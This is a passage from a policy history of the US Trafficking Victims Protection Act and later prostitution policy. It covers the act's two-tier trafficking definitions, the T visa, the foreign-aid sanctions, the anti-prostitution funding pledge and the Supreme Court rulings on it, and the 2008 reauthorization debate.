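The negotiators finished the protocol later in 2000. It defines trafficking as an act, such as recruitment, carried out by improper means for the purpose of exploitation. The definition refers to "the exploitation of the prostitution of others or other forms of sexual exploitation" without mentioning either forced or voluntary prostitution. The improper means include force, fraud and "the abuse of power or of a position of vulnerability".

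A separate clause deals with consent. A victim's consent to the intended exploitation is "irrelevant" if the trafficker used any of the listed means.

Both feminist camps could find support in this text. Abolitionists could point to the word "irrelevant" and argue that a destitute woman is always in a position of vulnerability, so anyone who recruits her for prostitution abuses that position. That reading comes close to MacKinnon's argument that poverty rules out consent. Supporters of sex workers' rights could reply that consent becomes irrelevant only if someone has used improper means, so an adult who knew what she was agreeing to, and whom nobody threatened, deceived or took advantage of, would not be a victim. Much depends on how broadly a court reads "vulnerability", which the negotiators left open.

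Americans were active on several sides of the talks. The legal scholar Chuang writes in *Rescuing trafficking from ideological capture* that the United States led the negotiations, and Berman notes that CATW led a network that lobbied the delegates. Congress could not simply copy the resulting protocol, though. According to GAATW's *Collateral Damage*, the United States did not sign it until 13 December, more than six weeks after the TVPA became law.

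### The two tiers in the statute

Congress dealt with the same disagreement by writing two definitions, one inside the other.

Congress defined the wider term, "sex trafficking", as the "recruitment, harboring, transportation, provision, or obtaining of a person" for a commercial sex act, meaning any sex act for which somebody gives or receives something of value. The definition does not require force, deception or crossing a border.

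The narrower definition, "severe forms of trafficking in persons", has two branches. The first covers sex trafficking where somebody uses "force, fraud, or coercion" to bring about the sex act, or where the person performing it is under 18. The second covers labour and services, where somebody recruits, moves or obtains a worker by force, fraud or coercion in order to hold them in involuntary servitude, peonage, debt bondage or slavery.

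The statute then gives a name to the people in each group. A "victim of a severe form of trafficking" has suffered something in the narrower definition. A "victim of trafficking" has been through either, so the term includes adults whom nobody coerced. Which term appears in a given provision decides who benefits from it:

| Provision of the TVPA | Whom it covers |
|---|---|
| New federal crime of sex trafficking | Adults induced by force, fraud or coercion, and anyone under 18 |
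| Benefits equal to a refugee's, for foreigners in the United States | Victims of severe forms, with an extra condition for adults |
| T visa | Victims of severe forms who meet further conditions |
| Assessment of other governments | Their efforts against severe forms |
| Grants to organisations serving victims in the United States | All victims of trafficking |
| Programmes to resettle or reintegrate victims abroad | All victims of trafficking |

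Summaries of the act often leave out one of its two tiers. Chuang says both the protocol and the TVPA define trafficking by force, fraud or coercion, which fairly describes the severe forms but omits the wider definition. GAATW similarly states that the act concerns only severe forms. That is true of the provisions under which someone could be imprisoned or allowed to stay in the country, but the wider definition determined whom publicly funded programmes could help, as the last two rows of the table show.

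On the labour side, Congress also closed the gap the Supreme Court had left in *Kozminski*. The new crime of forced labour covers anyone who obtains work through a scheme meant to make a person believe that refusing would lead to serious harm, even if the person is not physically confined. The maximum sentence is 20 years, or life if the victim dies or the crime involves kidnapping, aggravated sexual abuse or an attempt to kill.

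### Three cases

For example, a recruiter might arrange for a 30-year-old woman to come to New York and work in a brothel. She agrees, knows what the work is, keeps her share of the money and can leave whenever she likes. The recruiter has engaged in sex trafficking as Congress defined it, because he recruited her for commercial sex, and she is technically a victim of trafficking. But this is not a severe form of trafficking, because nobody forced, deceived or coerced her. Prosecutors therefore cannot charge the recruiter with the new crime, although older laws on prostitution and immigration may apply. The woman does not qualify for refugee-level benefits or a T visa, and the government can deport her, though a shelter with a grant under the act could still take her in.

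Now suppose the recruiter tells a woman she will wait tables and owe him $5,000 for the journey. When she arrives, a brothel owner takes her passport, tells her the work is sex, and charges so much for her room that the debt grows every week. He threatens to have her arrested as an illegal immigrant if she refuses.

This is a severe form of trafficking. The recruiter lied about the job, and the owner is coercing her, because Congress defined coercion to include threats to abuse the legal process as well as threats of serious harm. Each man could go to prison for life if he knew that fraud or coercion would be used to make her sell sex. Taking her passport is a separate crime, punishable by up to five years in prison. The court must also order restitution, which includes the greater of what her services earned the defendant and what she would have made at the minimum wage with overtime.

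The case becomes harder if the woman knew she would be selling sex and was lied to only about the debt. Debt bondage appears in the labour branch of the definition but not in the sex branch, so a prosecutor would have to argue that the lie about the debt was the fraud that induced her to sell sex, or that the owner used threats to enforce the debt. The Judiciary Committee's April version would have made this easier. It covered cases in which force, fraud, coercion or deception brought about the sex act "or any act or event contributing to such act", so a false promise at any stage might have been enough. The final text drops both that phrase and the word "deception".

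The third person is 17. Her age alone makes her case a severe form of trafficking, even though she went to the brothel willingly and nobody has threatened her or lied to her. Someone who recruits her knowing how old she is faces up to 20 years in prison. The maximum rises to life if he also uses force, fraud or coercion, or if the victim is under 14.

If the 17-year-old is a foreigner, she can get benefits without cooperating with the police, since that condition applies only to adults. To get a T visa, however, she has to comply with reasonable requests for help in the investigation, because Congress exempted only children under 15.

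### The drafters and what each side gained

It is not clear who first proposed the two tiers. They were in the bill by April 2000, when the House Judiciary Committee reported it. In a statement of 5 October, which the CSCE, a federal human rights commission, published as *Conference Report on H. R. 3244* (2000), Smith gave two congressional staff members much of the credit for the drafting. They were Grover Joseph Rees, his chief counsel and a former general counsel of the immigration service, and David Abramowitz, who worked for the Democrats. Smith did not say which of them, if either, thought of putting one definition inside the other. He also thanked Laura Lederer for her research and Horowitz for his support "from day one".

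Abolitionists could claim that federal law now defined recruiting any adult into prostitution as sex trafficking, whether or not she consented. The enacted TVPA also omitted the language they disliked most. The April version had mentioned "forced prostitution" in describing United Nations resolutions, and had contrasted trafficking with lesser offences "such as consensual sexual activity". The drafters shortened the findings generally, so these cuts may have had nothing to do with the feminist dispute, but the signatories of the January letters would have welcomed them.

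Supporters of sex workers' rights could claim that the wider definition did very little, because the new crimes, the visas and the assessments of foreign governments all required force, fraud or coercion unless the victim was a child. The Clinton administration had wanted roughly the same requirement in the treaty. Service providers concerned mainly with farm workers and domestic servants could point out that the act protected these workers on almost the same terms as women in brothels.

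Each side also had reason to complain. Some feminist groups had wanted the law to legalise prostitution so that criminals would gain less from it, but Congress did not do so. *Contemporary anti-trafficking legislation in the United States*, by NSWP, a network of sex workers' organisations, objects that the act does not distinguish legal from illegal sex work and does not protect people who sell sex voluntarily. Abolitionists had obtained a definition they could quote but not use against an ordinary pimp, and some later tried to remove the coercion requirement.

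The bargain postponed the argument over prostitution. This probably made it acceptable, since nobody had to give up a belief to vote for the bill or endorse it. The drawback was that the statute now contained a broad definition with few consequences, and a later Congress could attach more consequences to it without redefining anything.

Smith's explanation of the bill shows how far it had moved from the position taken in the January protests. He complained that authorities deported foreign women after brothel raids without asking "whether their participation was voluntary or involuntary". He said the bill's central principle was severe punishment for people who profit from bringing others into the sex trade "by force or fraud", or who force them into slavery. A rule about force separated voluntary from involuntary prostitution, which the coalition had told the administration not to do in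 the treaty.

### The T visa

In place of asylum, Congress created a new visa, called the T visa after its letter in the immigration code. Applicants had to be victims of a severe form of trafficking, be in the United States because of it, and show that deportation would cause "extreme hardship involving unusual and severe harm". Those aged 15 or over also had to comply with reasonable requests from investigators and prosecutors.

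The visa comes with permission to work. After three years the holder can apply for permanent residence, but must show good moral character and either continued cooperation or the same kind of extreme hardship. A victim's spouse and children, and the parents of a victim under 21, may also receive visas if the Attorney General thinks this necessary to avoid extreme hardship.

Congress limited T visas to 5,000 a year, not counting relatives, and put the same limit on later grants of permanent residence. It also required the Attorney General to report each year how many eligible people the limits shut out. Congress relied on a weak estimate that 50,000 women and children were trafficked into the country each year. If it was right, there were enough visas for at most a tenth of them.

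The cap looks like an answer to Krikorian's fear of an open-ended category, although Smith does not explain it in his statement. Lamar Smith submitted the Judiciary Committee's report on the bill in April, which would have given him a chance to press for limits. Unlike refugees granted asylum, most adult victims have to help the police in order to stay on a T visa. Congress wanted them as potential witnesses because, as Chris Smith pointed out, deporting the women after a raid left nobody to testify against the traffickers. But a woman who fears what a trafficker might do to her family at home may find the condition hard to meet.

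The requirement also applies to benefits. Before an adult can receive them, the Department of Health and Human Services has to certify that she is willing to help with the prosecution. She must also have made a genuine application for a T visa, or the Attorney General must be keeping her in the country as a witness.

Congress added some protections for victims in custody to address cases like El Monte. As far as practicable, the authorities must keep victims out of places unsuitable for crime victims, provide medical care, and protect them from their traffickers.

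### Minimum standards, sanctions and the waiver

The foreign policy provisions rest on four minimum standards. A government should prohibit severe forms of trafficking and punish them. It should punish the worst cases, including sex trafficking by force and any trafficking that causes a death, as seriously as it punishes crimes such as forcible sexual assault. Its penalties for all severe forms should be strict enough to deter traffickers. And it should make "serious and sustained efforts" to eliminate severe forms of trafficking.

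The last standard is the hardest to measure, so Congress listed seven factors to consider. They include whether the government investigates cases vigorously, whether it protects victims rather than jailing them, and whether it prosecutes its own officials involved in trafficking.

By 1 June each year, the Secretary of State has to sort countries into three lists: those whose governments fully comply with the standards, those whose governments do not yet comply but are making significant efforts to do so, and those whose governments do neither. These lists are the origin of the tiers in the annual TIP Report.

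Only governments on the third list can face sanctions, and Congress delayed these until the reports of 2003. The president then has between 45 and 90 days to choose a response. He can withhold aid that is neither humanitarian nor related to trade, and instruct American representatives at the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and similar bodies to vote against most loans. He can also report that the country already faces comparable restrictions over human rights, or that it has since improved. Or he can continue some or all of the aid if that would serve the purposes of the act or the national interest.

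The final act was a compromise between the bills of 1999. It requires the State Department to judge other governments and the president to make a formal decision about the worst of them. But it allows waivers in "the national interest," a phrase broad enough to justify almost any waiver. This suited Horowitz, who thought publishing the facts mattered more than the penalty, and it gave the administration most of the discretion it had asked for.

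Congress went further to meet Jay Lintner's objection that aid cuts would hurt the poor. Under the act, the president "shall" waive the cuts when necessary to avoid serious harm to vulnerable people, including women and children, so at least on paper he must keep the aid flowing in those cases.

In the debate on 11 October, Jesse Helms, the conservative chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, described harsher penalties than the act contains. According to the record of the U.S. Congress, he denied that withholding aid was a sanction, because "foreign aid is not an entitlement". He also said that if a government received no American aid, its officials would be barred from American soil. The act instead allows the president to stop paying for those officials to take part in educational and cultural exchanges.

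The act also allows the president to impose financial sanctions on individual foreign traffickers. It authorised about $95 million over two years for all its programmes, though Congress still had to appropriate the money separately.

### The Violence Against Women Act and the final votes

The House passed H.R. 3244 by voice vote on 9 May. The Women's Congressional Policy Institute's *House Passes International Trafficking Bill* (2000) reports that the House used a fast procedure that allows no amendments and requires a two-thirds majority, so House leaders probably did not expect a serious fight. The Senate passed its own version in July, after Sam Brownback, a Kansas Republican, and Wellstone had worked on the bill together. By October, Smith was calling the measure the Smith–Gejdenson–Brownback–Wellstone bill, which put the sponsor of one of the rival proposals among its four named authors.

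House and Senate negotiators then had to agree on a single text, and they greatly expanded the bill. The biggest addition renewed the Violence Against Women Act of 1994, which paid for shelters, police training and a national hotline for victims of domestic violence. Smith had cosponsored the renewal. The negotiators also added several measures that had little or nothing to do with trafficking. One, known as Aimee's law, let a state claim money from another state that had released a violent criminal early if he then committed a similar crime. Others covered compensation for victims of terrorism and the enforcement of state liquor laws.

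Combining the bills helped the two main ones, on trafficking and domestic violence. The package might win over senators who cared little about trafficking but wanted the money for shelters, as well as conservatives who were lukewarm about federal programmes on domestic violence but wanted to act against sexual slavery. The session was nearly over, and Brownback told the Senate that about 150 bills were competing for floor time. Trent Lott, the Republican leader, gave the combined bill a whole day.

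On 6 October the House approved the combined bill by 371 votes to 1. Voteview's *106th Congress > House > Vote 1124* (2000) records this as roll call 518, and Brownback cited the same figures to the Senate five days later.

The only real danger to the bill in the Senate was a point of order that Fred Thompson, a Tennessee Republican, raised against Aimee's law. If it had succeeded, the bill would have gone back to the House, and Brownback warned that there was no time for that. The Senate rejected the objection 90 to 5 and then passed the whole bill 95 to 0, according to the Women's Congressional Policy Institute (2000).

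The near unanimity is weaker evidence of support for the trafficking provisions than it seems, because nobody could vote on them separately. Dianne Feinstein, a California Democrat, said in her speech that she would concentrate on the bill's domestic violence, terrorism and liquor provisions. Patrick Leahy of Vermont, who had worked on the trafficking provisions, used part of his time to argue that if states had to pay for each other's criminals, they should also have to pay for each other's air pollution. The voice vote in May is better evidence that the trafficking bill had wide support on its own, but a voice vote leaves no record of who supported it.

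Nine months after the quarrel over the newspaper column, both camps were still willing to be named together as supporters of the bill. Smith's list of endorsers included Colson and Steinem, the Family Research Council and Equality Now, and the National Association of Evangelicals and the Religious Action Center of Reform Judaism. Brownback also told the Senate that the bill's supporters ranged from Steinem to Colson.

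The bill's supporters could endorse it while disagreeing about what it stood for. Smith described it as "pro-woman, pro-child, pro-human rights, pro-family values, and anti-crime". According to the Women's Congressional Policy Institute, Connie Morella, a Maryland Republican, said after the House vote that the bill was a message to women everywhere that their "minds and bodies are their own". Smith would not have accepted that phrase in a debate on abortion. Clinton signed the bill on 28 October.

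## Prostitution policy under the Bush administration, 2001–2008, and the court cases that followed

The TVPA's two-tier definition of trafficking left open what the government should do about unforced prostitution. Between 2001 and 2003, the Bush administration and its allies in Congress settled much of that question through appointments, a presidential directive and grant rules, without changing the definition.

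### Appointments

The President's Interagency Council on Women ended with Clinton's presidency. Laura Lederer, who had brought Equality Now into the coalition, worked at the State Department from 2001 to 2009. She advised Paula Dobriansky, the under secretary for global affairs, on trafficking and ran the group of senior officials who coordinated work on it across departments.

Early in 2003 John Miller, a former Republican congressman from Washington State, took over the office that writes the TIP Report. Berman, citing the New York Times, says that evangelicals, other conservatives and the Hudson Institute, where Michael Horowitz worked, had wanted him in the job. Miller thought that trafficking in women "cannot be viewed separately from prostitution".

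Officials told the same newspaper that Bush's interest in the subject came from a coalition of white evangelicals with unusual influence in the White House. In September 2003 he devoted part of his speech to the United Nations General Assembly to the sex trade, which Berman interprets as a favour to those voters. The feminists in the alliance had no comparable influence over a Republican president. They got much of what they wanted on prostitution during these years, probably because evangelicals wanted it too.

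### NSPD-22

Bush's main statement on prostitution is National Security Presidential Directive 22 (NSPD-22). Sources disagree about its date. The Department of Justice's *Report on Activities to Combat Human Trafficking* gives 25 February 2002, but the directive itself, the White House's *Combating Trafficking in Persons* (2002), is dated 16 December 2002. The White House announced it in a press release, *Trafficking in Persons National Security Presidential Directive*, on 25 February 2003. The Justice Department therefore seems to have given the date of the announcement with the wrong year.

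In the directive, Bush called American policy "an abolitionist approach to trafficking in persons". He said that the government opposed prostitution, pimping and brothel-keeping because they contributed to trafficking, and that no country should regulate them as legitimate work. The press release repeated that prostitution was harmful and contributed to trafficking, but left out the word "abolitionist" and the sentence about legitimate work.

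Bush also adopted the TVPA's definitions in the directive, so prosecutors still had to prove coercion in cases involving adults. The government now officially regarded prostitution as a cause of trafficking, a weaker claim than CATW's view that the two are the same. Most of the directive dealt with training, diplomacy and coordination, but Bush also told departments to align their spending priorities with the policy and to produce plans within 90 days. The policy affected other organisations most through grants.

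### The two funding conditions of 2003

Congress attached conditions on prostitution to two sources of funding in 2003. The first was the United States Leadership Against HIV/AIDS, Tuberculosis, and Malaria Act, which authorised $15 billion over five years. Bush signed it in May. Chris Smith, the TVPA's chief sponsor, had proposed the stricter of the act's two conditions in committee.

The milder condition barred anyone from spending the act's money on promoting or advocating the legalisation or practice of prostitution. The other, known as the anti-prostitution pledge, required any group receiving the money to have "a policy explicitly opposing prostitution and sex trafficking". A clinic that spent American money only on testing pregnant women still had to adopt the policy, and it could not then use a private donor's money to argue for legal brothels.

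The act expressly allowed recipients to give condoms, test kits and medical care to people who sold sex. In January 2004 Congress exempted the Global Fund, the World Health Organization, other United Nations agencies and an international vaccine programme.

The second law was the TVPA's first reauthorization, which Bush signed in December 2003. It let victims sue their traffickers in federal court and barred the use of anti-trafficking money to promote prostitution or its legalisation. Organisations running programmes for victims of sex trafficking had to state in their grant application or agreement that they did not "promote, support, or advocate" either one. Groups that helped people only after they had left the trade were exempt. The rule applied only to trafficking money, although Berman describes it as covering any organisation with American government funding.

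An organisation with no opinion on prostitution could honestly sign the statement in the trafficking law, but it had to form an opinion to receive AIDS money. Officials may not always have observed this difference. Layli Miller-Muro, who directed the Tahirih Justice Center, a women's rights group in Virginia, told The Nation that the group had applied to the State Department for money to provide training on trafficking in India. She said officials replied that the group had no policy on prostitution, and she understood this to be one reason they turned it down. Ann Jordan, who ran the anti-trafficking programme at the human rights organisation later called Global Rights, said that groups expecting a new round of grants were afraid to discuss legalisation at all.

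### Who signed and who refused

At first only foreign organisations had to take the AIDS pledge, because Justice Department lawyers had advised that imposing it on American ones might be unconstitutional. They withdrew that advice in 2004, and the agencies extended the pledge to American groups in 2005.

Most organisations that depended on the money signed. Brazil's AIDS programme, which worked closely with sex workers' associations, refused in 2005 and gave up about $40 million. DKT International, an American charity that sells cheap condoms in poor countries, also refused and lost a grant for work in Vietnam. The Indian organisation SANGRAM, which trained sex workers to distribute condoms and teach each other about HIV, gave up American funding too.

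Supporters of the pledge had several reasons for it. In the AIDS act, Congress found that prostitution degrades women and children and that the United States should try to eradicate it. If buying sex spreads HIV and harms the people who sell it, a government can reasonably want partners who want less of it. The government later argued in court that a partner who opposed prostitution in its American-funded work but praised it elsewhere would confuse the message. A grant for clinics also frees a group's other funds for lobbying.

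The coalition's members also believed that demand for commercial sex caused trafficking. Janice Shaw Crouse of Concerned Women for America, whom Berman quotes, called it "the driving force behind sex trafficking". On that view, a health project that treated prostitution as ordinary work helped traffickers even while it prevented infections.

Opponents answered that AIDS workers need the trust of people who sell sex, and that a group that has formally condemned prostitution will find that trust harder to win. In the best-known successes, such as the Sonagachi project in Calcutta, sex workers persuaded colleagues and brothel owners to insist on condoms. An official who opposed prostitution could easily mistake such a project for advocacy of it.

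Research on the pledge's effects is mostly qualitative. Joanna Busza, a public health researcher, described in 2006 how the change in American policy had undermined a project for migrant women in Cambodian brothels. Melissa Ditmore and Dan Allman published a broader study in the *Journal of the International AIDS Society* in 2013. They gathered accounts from organisations receiving American AIDS money and combined several cases into a single narrative, so that no reader could identify an organisation and put its funding at risk. Some groups had ended services for sex workers at once, others had phased them out, and some had stopped applying for American money. The effects depended largely on how individual officials and managers interpreted the rule, and new guidance in 2010 had not clarified what groups were allowed to do.

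This is good evidence that the pledge led some organisations to withdraw further than the law required, but weak evidence of how many did, because a composite story cannot be counted or checked and Ditmore had long written in support of sex workers' rights. The pledge probably did some harm to HIV prevention, but neither study measured infections, so they cannot establish how much.

### The pledge in court

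DKT sued and lost. In 2007 the federal appeals court in Washington held that the government may choose who speaks for it, and that DKT could set up a separate organisation to make the pledge and receive the money.

Courts ruled against the government in a second case, brought by the Alliance for Open Society International (AOSI), part of the philanthropist George Soros's network, and Pathfinder International, a reproductive health charity. Both groups worked on HIV prevention and did not want to take a position for or against prostitution. They feared that the pledge would offend some host governments, make it harder to work with people who sold sex, and force them to censor privately funded discussions. A federal judge in New York blocked enforcement against them in 2006, and the appeals court there agreed in 2011, which left two appeals courts in conflict.

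On 20 June 2013 the Supreme Court ruled for the organisations by six votes to two, with Elena Kagan taking no part. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that Congress can choose what to fund, and may refuse to fund advocacy of legal prostitution, but cannot use its funding to control what a recipient says outside the programme. He concluded that the pledge did this, because an organisation cannot oppose prostitution while spending American money and be neutral about it the rest of the time.

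The government had pointed to guidelines that allowed a recipient to have an affiliate that did not take the pledge. Roberts thought this did not help, because a clearly separate affiliate would not be speaking for the recipient, and if the public associated the two, the recipient could speak through the affiliate only with "evident hypocrisy".

Antonin Scalia, joined by Clarence Thomas, thought the pledge was simply a sensible way of choosing partners. If Hamas ran an efficient welfare system, he wrote, nobody could object to excluding it from an American food programme. His argument is strongest for groups that campaign against a programme's goals. But AOSI and Pathfinder were neutral and had to adopt a belief to keep their grants.

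The ruling left open whether the groups' foreign affiliates also had to be exempt. Many large charities work through separately incorporated bodies in each country, often with the same name and logo. The lower courts held that forcing an affiliate to take the pledge would in effect force the American group to express the same view. On 29 June 2020 the Supreme Court disagreed, five to three, again without Kagan. Brett Kavanaugh based his opinion on the rules that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights and that separately incorporated organisations are legally separate.

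Stephen Breyer, joined by Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Sonia Sotomayor, argued in dissent that the case was about the American organisations' own speech. He reasoned that when a local Pathfinder office condemns prostitution, people who hear it will think that Pathfinder as a whole does too. Roberts and Samuel Alito were the only justices in the majority in both cases. American organisations have been free of the pledge since 2013, but foreign ones, including the Americans' own affiliates, can still be required to take it. Neither case concerned the separate statement required by the trafficking law.

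### The 2005 reauthorization and the turn to American pimps

After changing the government's stated position and which groups it funded, the abolitionists turned to prostitution inside the United States. The TVPA's second reauthorization, the 2005 act that Bush signed in January 2006, authorised grants for investigating trafficking of Americans and for studying the country's illegal sex trade. The research had to cover people who bought sex as well as victims and traffickers, which gave the TVPA's broad definition some practical use.

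By 2007 the coalition was unhappy with the Justice Department. On 5 October the Coalition Against Trafficking in Women (2007) sent the acting attorney general a letter with about a hundred signatures. The signers included Gloria Steinem, Catharine MacKinnon, Jessica Neuwirth of Equality Now and Kim Gandy, president of the National Organization for Women. Horowitz, Richard Cizik of the National Association of Evangelicals, Barrett Duke of the Southern Baptist Convention and Beverly LaHaye of Concerned Women for America also signed, as did John Miller, who had left the State Department.

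The signers objected mainly to a model law that the department had urged states to adopt, which required proof of force, fraud or coercion in sex trafficking cases involving adults. They argued that terrified women, many of them emotionally bound to the men who abused them, often cannot give such evidence. They also thought the requirement gave traffickers a reason to use more violence, since a woman who was frightened enough would never testify. They wanted prosecutors to make more use of laws like the one in Washington, D.C., under which arranging another person's prostitution is a crime by itself.

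The model law also classed prostitution under "labor or services", which the signers said would make pimps lawful employers and contradict NSPD-22. The department pointed out that the model law expressly classed commercial sex as a service, not labour, and said that nothing in it legalised prostitution.

The Department of Justice (2007) replied on 27 November that the model law was meant to supplement existing laws on pimping, and that no state had repealed those laws when adopting it. Only five states had criminal laws against trafficking before April 2005, and 33 had them by November 2007. The department also argued that dropping the coercion requirement would save prosecutors little work, because even under the Mann Act, the old federal law on interstate prostitution, they usually need the woman as a witness. Once she trusts them enough to describe the prostitution, they can often learn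 about the coercion too.

The department added that it had "faced no problems" convicting traffickers under the existing standard. But convictions come from cases where victims did testify, and CATW was worried about the cases that prosecutors never brought. CATW had no figures for those cases, though. It claimed that trafficking had not declined despite more prosecutions, which would be hard to know when nobody could measure trafficking reliably.

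NSPD-22 also created a problem for the people who had welcomed it. The signers wanted Congress to make it easier to prosecute traffickers for tax crimes, such as failing to file wage forms. The department replied that prosecutors would then have to prove a pimp was the legal employer of the women he sold, and that under NSPD-22 it would not take a position that might make prostitution look like work.

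### The Wilberforce bill

In October 2007 Tom Lantos, a California Democrat, introduced the next reauthorization, which he named after William Wilberforce, the British evangelical who campaigned against the slave trade. The coalition generally supported the bill but wanted it to cover pimping. Its members met in Washington on 1 November to lobby the House Judiciary Committee, as Christianity Today's *Group Wants to Add Pimping to Anti-Trafficking Bill* (2007) reports. The House passed a revised bill on 4 December.

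The new crime would have been called sex trafficking and carried up to ten years in prison. It would have applied to anyone who "persuades, induces, or entices any individual to engage in prostitution" that was illegal under any law. The existing crime, which did require coercion or a child victim, would have become "aggravated sex trafficking".

Federal law already punished persuading an adult to travel between states for prostitution. The House bill would have required only that the persuasion affect interstate commerce. The Congressional Research Service's *William Wilberforce Trafficking Victims Protection Reauthorization Act of 2007* (2008) notes that courts often accept a very small effect on commerce, so the expansion could have been significant. A man who persuaded his girlfriend to sell sex in the city where they both lived might have committed federal sex trafficking if he arranged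 meetings by telephone.

Ann Jordan told Christianity Today that treating pimping as trafficking assumed that everyone in prostitution was a victim, and that the law already recognised psychological coercion. She also doubted that Congress had the power to define pimping as trafficking, because federal trafficking law rested on the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery. This objection was weaker than her others because the House bill relied on Congress's power over commerce.

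On 23 January 2008 Global Rights (2008) and dozens of organisations and scholars wrote to the leading senators. The signatories included the American Civil Liberties Union, Human Rights Watch, the National Coalition Against Domestic Violence and the Coalition of Immokalee Workers, a farm workers' group from Florida. They argued that prostitution, like farm work, is not inherently trafficking, and that moving the coercion offence out of the chapter on slavery would separate it from forced labour. They feared that investigators would then neglect workers outside the sex trade.

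They also warned that the statistics would become meaningless. Police made about 100,000 prostitution-related arrests a year, while the government estimated that 14,500 to 17,500 foreigners were trafficked into the country. If the arrests counted as trafficking, they would far outnumber the cases involving coercion. The letter also suggested that no more than a tenth of prostitution cases might involve real trafficking, but this seems to have been a guess.

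The Justice Department was the more powerful opponent. On 9 November the Department of Justice (2007) had complained in a letter to the House Judiciary Committee that the bill would remove it from parts of the process of identifying victims. After the House vote, the department warned that the bill would turn the FBI and its own child exploitation prosecutors into "a national vice squad". It thought 17,000 local police departments could handle ordinary pimping better than federal agents.

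That argument depended on local police pursuing the right people. Heiges (2009), in the *Minnesota Law Review*, finds that state enforcement still fell mainly on people who sold sex, while those who financed and profited from trafficking largely escaped it. The number of arrests therefore showed little about how well states dealt with pimps, but this did not mean that federal agents would do better.

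Conservatives were divided too. The Heritage Foundation's *Human Trafficking Reauthorization Would Undermine Existing Anti-Trafficking Efforts and Constitutional Federalism* argued that the House bill trivialised trafficking by equating it with common crimes such as pimping. The Rutherford Institute, a conservative civil liberties group, and the libertarian writer Doug Bandow signed the Global Rights letter, so both sides now had left–right coalitions.

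Supporters of the House bill kept pressing the Senate. In Prostitution Research & Education's *PRE supports federal legal response to domestic as well as international trafficking* (2008), a group of Californians asked Senator Dianne Feinstein to pass it unchanged. The organisation wrongly claimed that existing law made victims testify to physical coercion or kidnapping, when fraud or threats were enough. In June, service providers in the New York Anti-Trafficking Network (NYATN) argued from their own cases that the coercion requirement was workable. NYATN (2008) told Congress that victims with support from lawyers and social workers were willing to testify, and that many urgently wanted to.

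### What Congress enacted

Joe Biden introduced a Senate version in May 2008, and most of the final act's criminal provisions came from it. In December Howard Berman, another California Democrat, introduced a new bill combining parts of both versions. The House and Senate passed it on 10 December, and Bush signed it on 23 December. The crime of sex trafficking still requires coercion or a child victim. The Congressional Research Service describes the resulting criminal law in detail.

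| Issue | House bill, December 2007 | Act of December 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Persuading an adult to sell sex, without coercion | A federal crime called sex trafficking, with up to 10 years in prison | No new crime; the older law on interstate travel remained |
| Sex trafficking by force, fraud or coercion | Moved out of the chapter on slavery and renamed | Stayed in the chapter on slavery |
| A child victim's age | No need to prove that the defendant knew it | No need to prove this if he had a reasonable chance to observe the child |
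| Financial pressure | A separate crime, with up to 5 years in prison | Can count as "serious harm", and so as coercion |
| Model state law | The Justice Department had to promote laws like the bill | The department had to promote a second model, based partly on the Washington, D.C., prostitution laws |

Although the abolitionists lost on the principle, they got some of the changes they wanted. Congress defined serious harm to include psychological, financial and reputational harm, and the bill's drafters mentioned isolation, lack of sleep and preying on a drug addiction in an accompanying statement. Prosecutors could also convict someone who recklessly ignored signs of coercion, without having to prove he knew of it. These changes made it easier to convict a pimp who kept a woman working by controlling her heroin, but cases in which a pimp's adult partner insisted she was there by choice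 were still mainly a matter for the states.

Congress also included a section stating that nothing in the act treated prostitution as a valid form of employment. This addressed CATW's complaint about the word "services" without criminalizing anyone.

The act's supporters celebrated it as a victory. Townhall's *The Power of One-Plus-Many Produced Historic Anti-Trafficking Legislation*, a column by a coalition member, credits Horowitz with holding the group together through months of negotiation and dozens of calls to House staff. It also praises the lobbying of Concerned Women for America and the Southern Baptists, and calls the law a great achievement of the Bush administration. It does not mention that Bush's Justice Department had fought the House bill for a year, or that the law did not include the crime the coalition had asked for.

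### Chuang's argument and the abolitionists' answer

Janie Chuang argues that by the end of this period abolitionists had captured trafficking policy. She says that they got the United States to make funding for governments, organisations and contractors conditional on opposition to prostitution, and that they spread a simple story in which trafficking means wicked men forcing innocent women and girls into sexual slavery. She considers this story perhaps their greatest success because it influenced what police looked for and which projects donors funded.

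Chuang argues that most trafficking happens outside the sex trade and grows out of poverty, risky migration and badly regulated work, and that police raids on brothels do nothing about those causes. She also argues that comparing the anti-trafficking campaign to the fight against slavery made its leaders unwilling to ask whether their methods worked. She rejects both the claim that all prostitution is forced and the sex workers' rights claim that it is a job like any other, because she thinks neither is adequately supported by evidence.

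Abolitionists would deny that they captured anything and say they applied a view they had held openly since the 1980s. If prostitution exploits women because poverty leaves them no real choice, as MacKinnon argues, then a government that fights trafficking while tolerating brothels is fighting only part of the problem. Their conduct in 2007 suggests that they were sincere. They publicly attacked the Justice Department over a requirement that most of their political allies could have accepted, even though the same administration had given them the directive and the pledge.

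The movement's consistency does not rebut Chuang's main complaint, because a movement can sincerely hold one view for twenty years and still draw money and attention away from farm workers and domestic servants. The more serious problem for her argument is that the movement's capture of policy was incomplete. Her argument describes the State Department and the grant rules well, but the Justice Department kept coercion at the centre of criminal law, and Congress sided with the Justice Department in 2008.

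### Members who left or lost influence

Some members of the original coalition left because it turned against prostitution, but Bromfield and Capous-Desyllas do not name them or their organisations. Tara McKelvey, in a 2004 *American Prospect* article that Berman cites, wrote that the coalition had worked well and that its trouble began with the new test on prostitution.

Equality Now, the National Organization for Women, the National Association of Evangelicals, Concerned Women for America and the Salvation Army were all still involved in 2007. Planned Parenthood and the Feminist Majority Foundation, whose presidents had signed Equality Now's earlier letter, did not sign CATW's letter to the Justice Department. The National Council of Churches, the US Fund for UNICEF and Freedom House, which had belonged to the Initiative Against Sexual Trafficking in 2000, did not sign it either. These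 five groups may have left the coalition, or they may not have been asked to sign.

The clearest losers were groups that had wanted the TVPA mainly because it would help victims of all kinds of forced labour. Service providers were divided. The Polaris Project and GEMS, which worked with trafficked women and girls, signed CATW's letter, but the Coalition to Abolish Slavery and Trafficking in Los Angeles and the International Rescue Committee signed the one from Global Rights. The Global Rights signatories said that many of them had helped to develop the TVPA. They ended their letter with a quotation from Paul Wellstone, the senator who had done most to bring work other than prostitution into the law and who had died in a plane crash in October 2002. In the quoted speech, given to the Senate in July 2000, he described trafficking as being for "forced prostitution or forced labor".

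## What the law achieved, and how far the evidence goes

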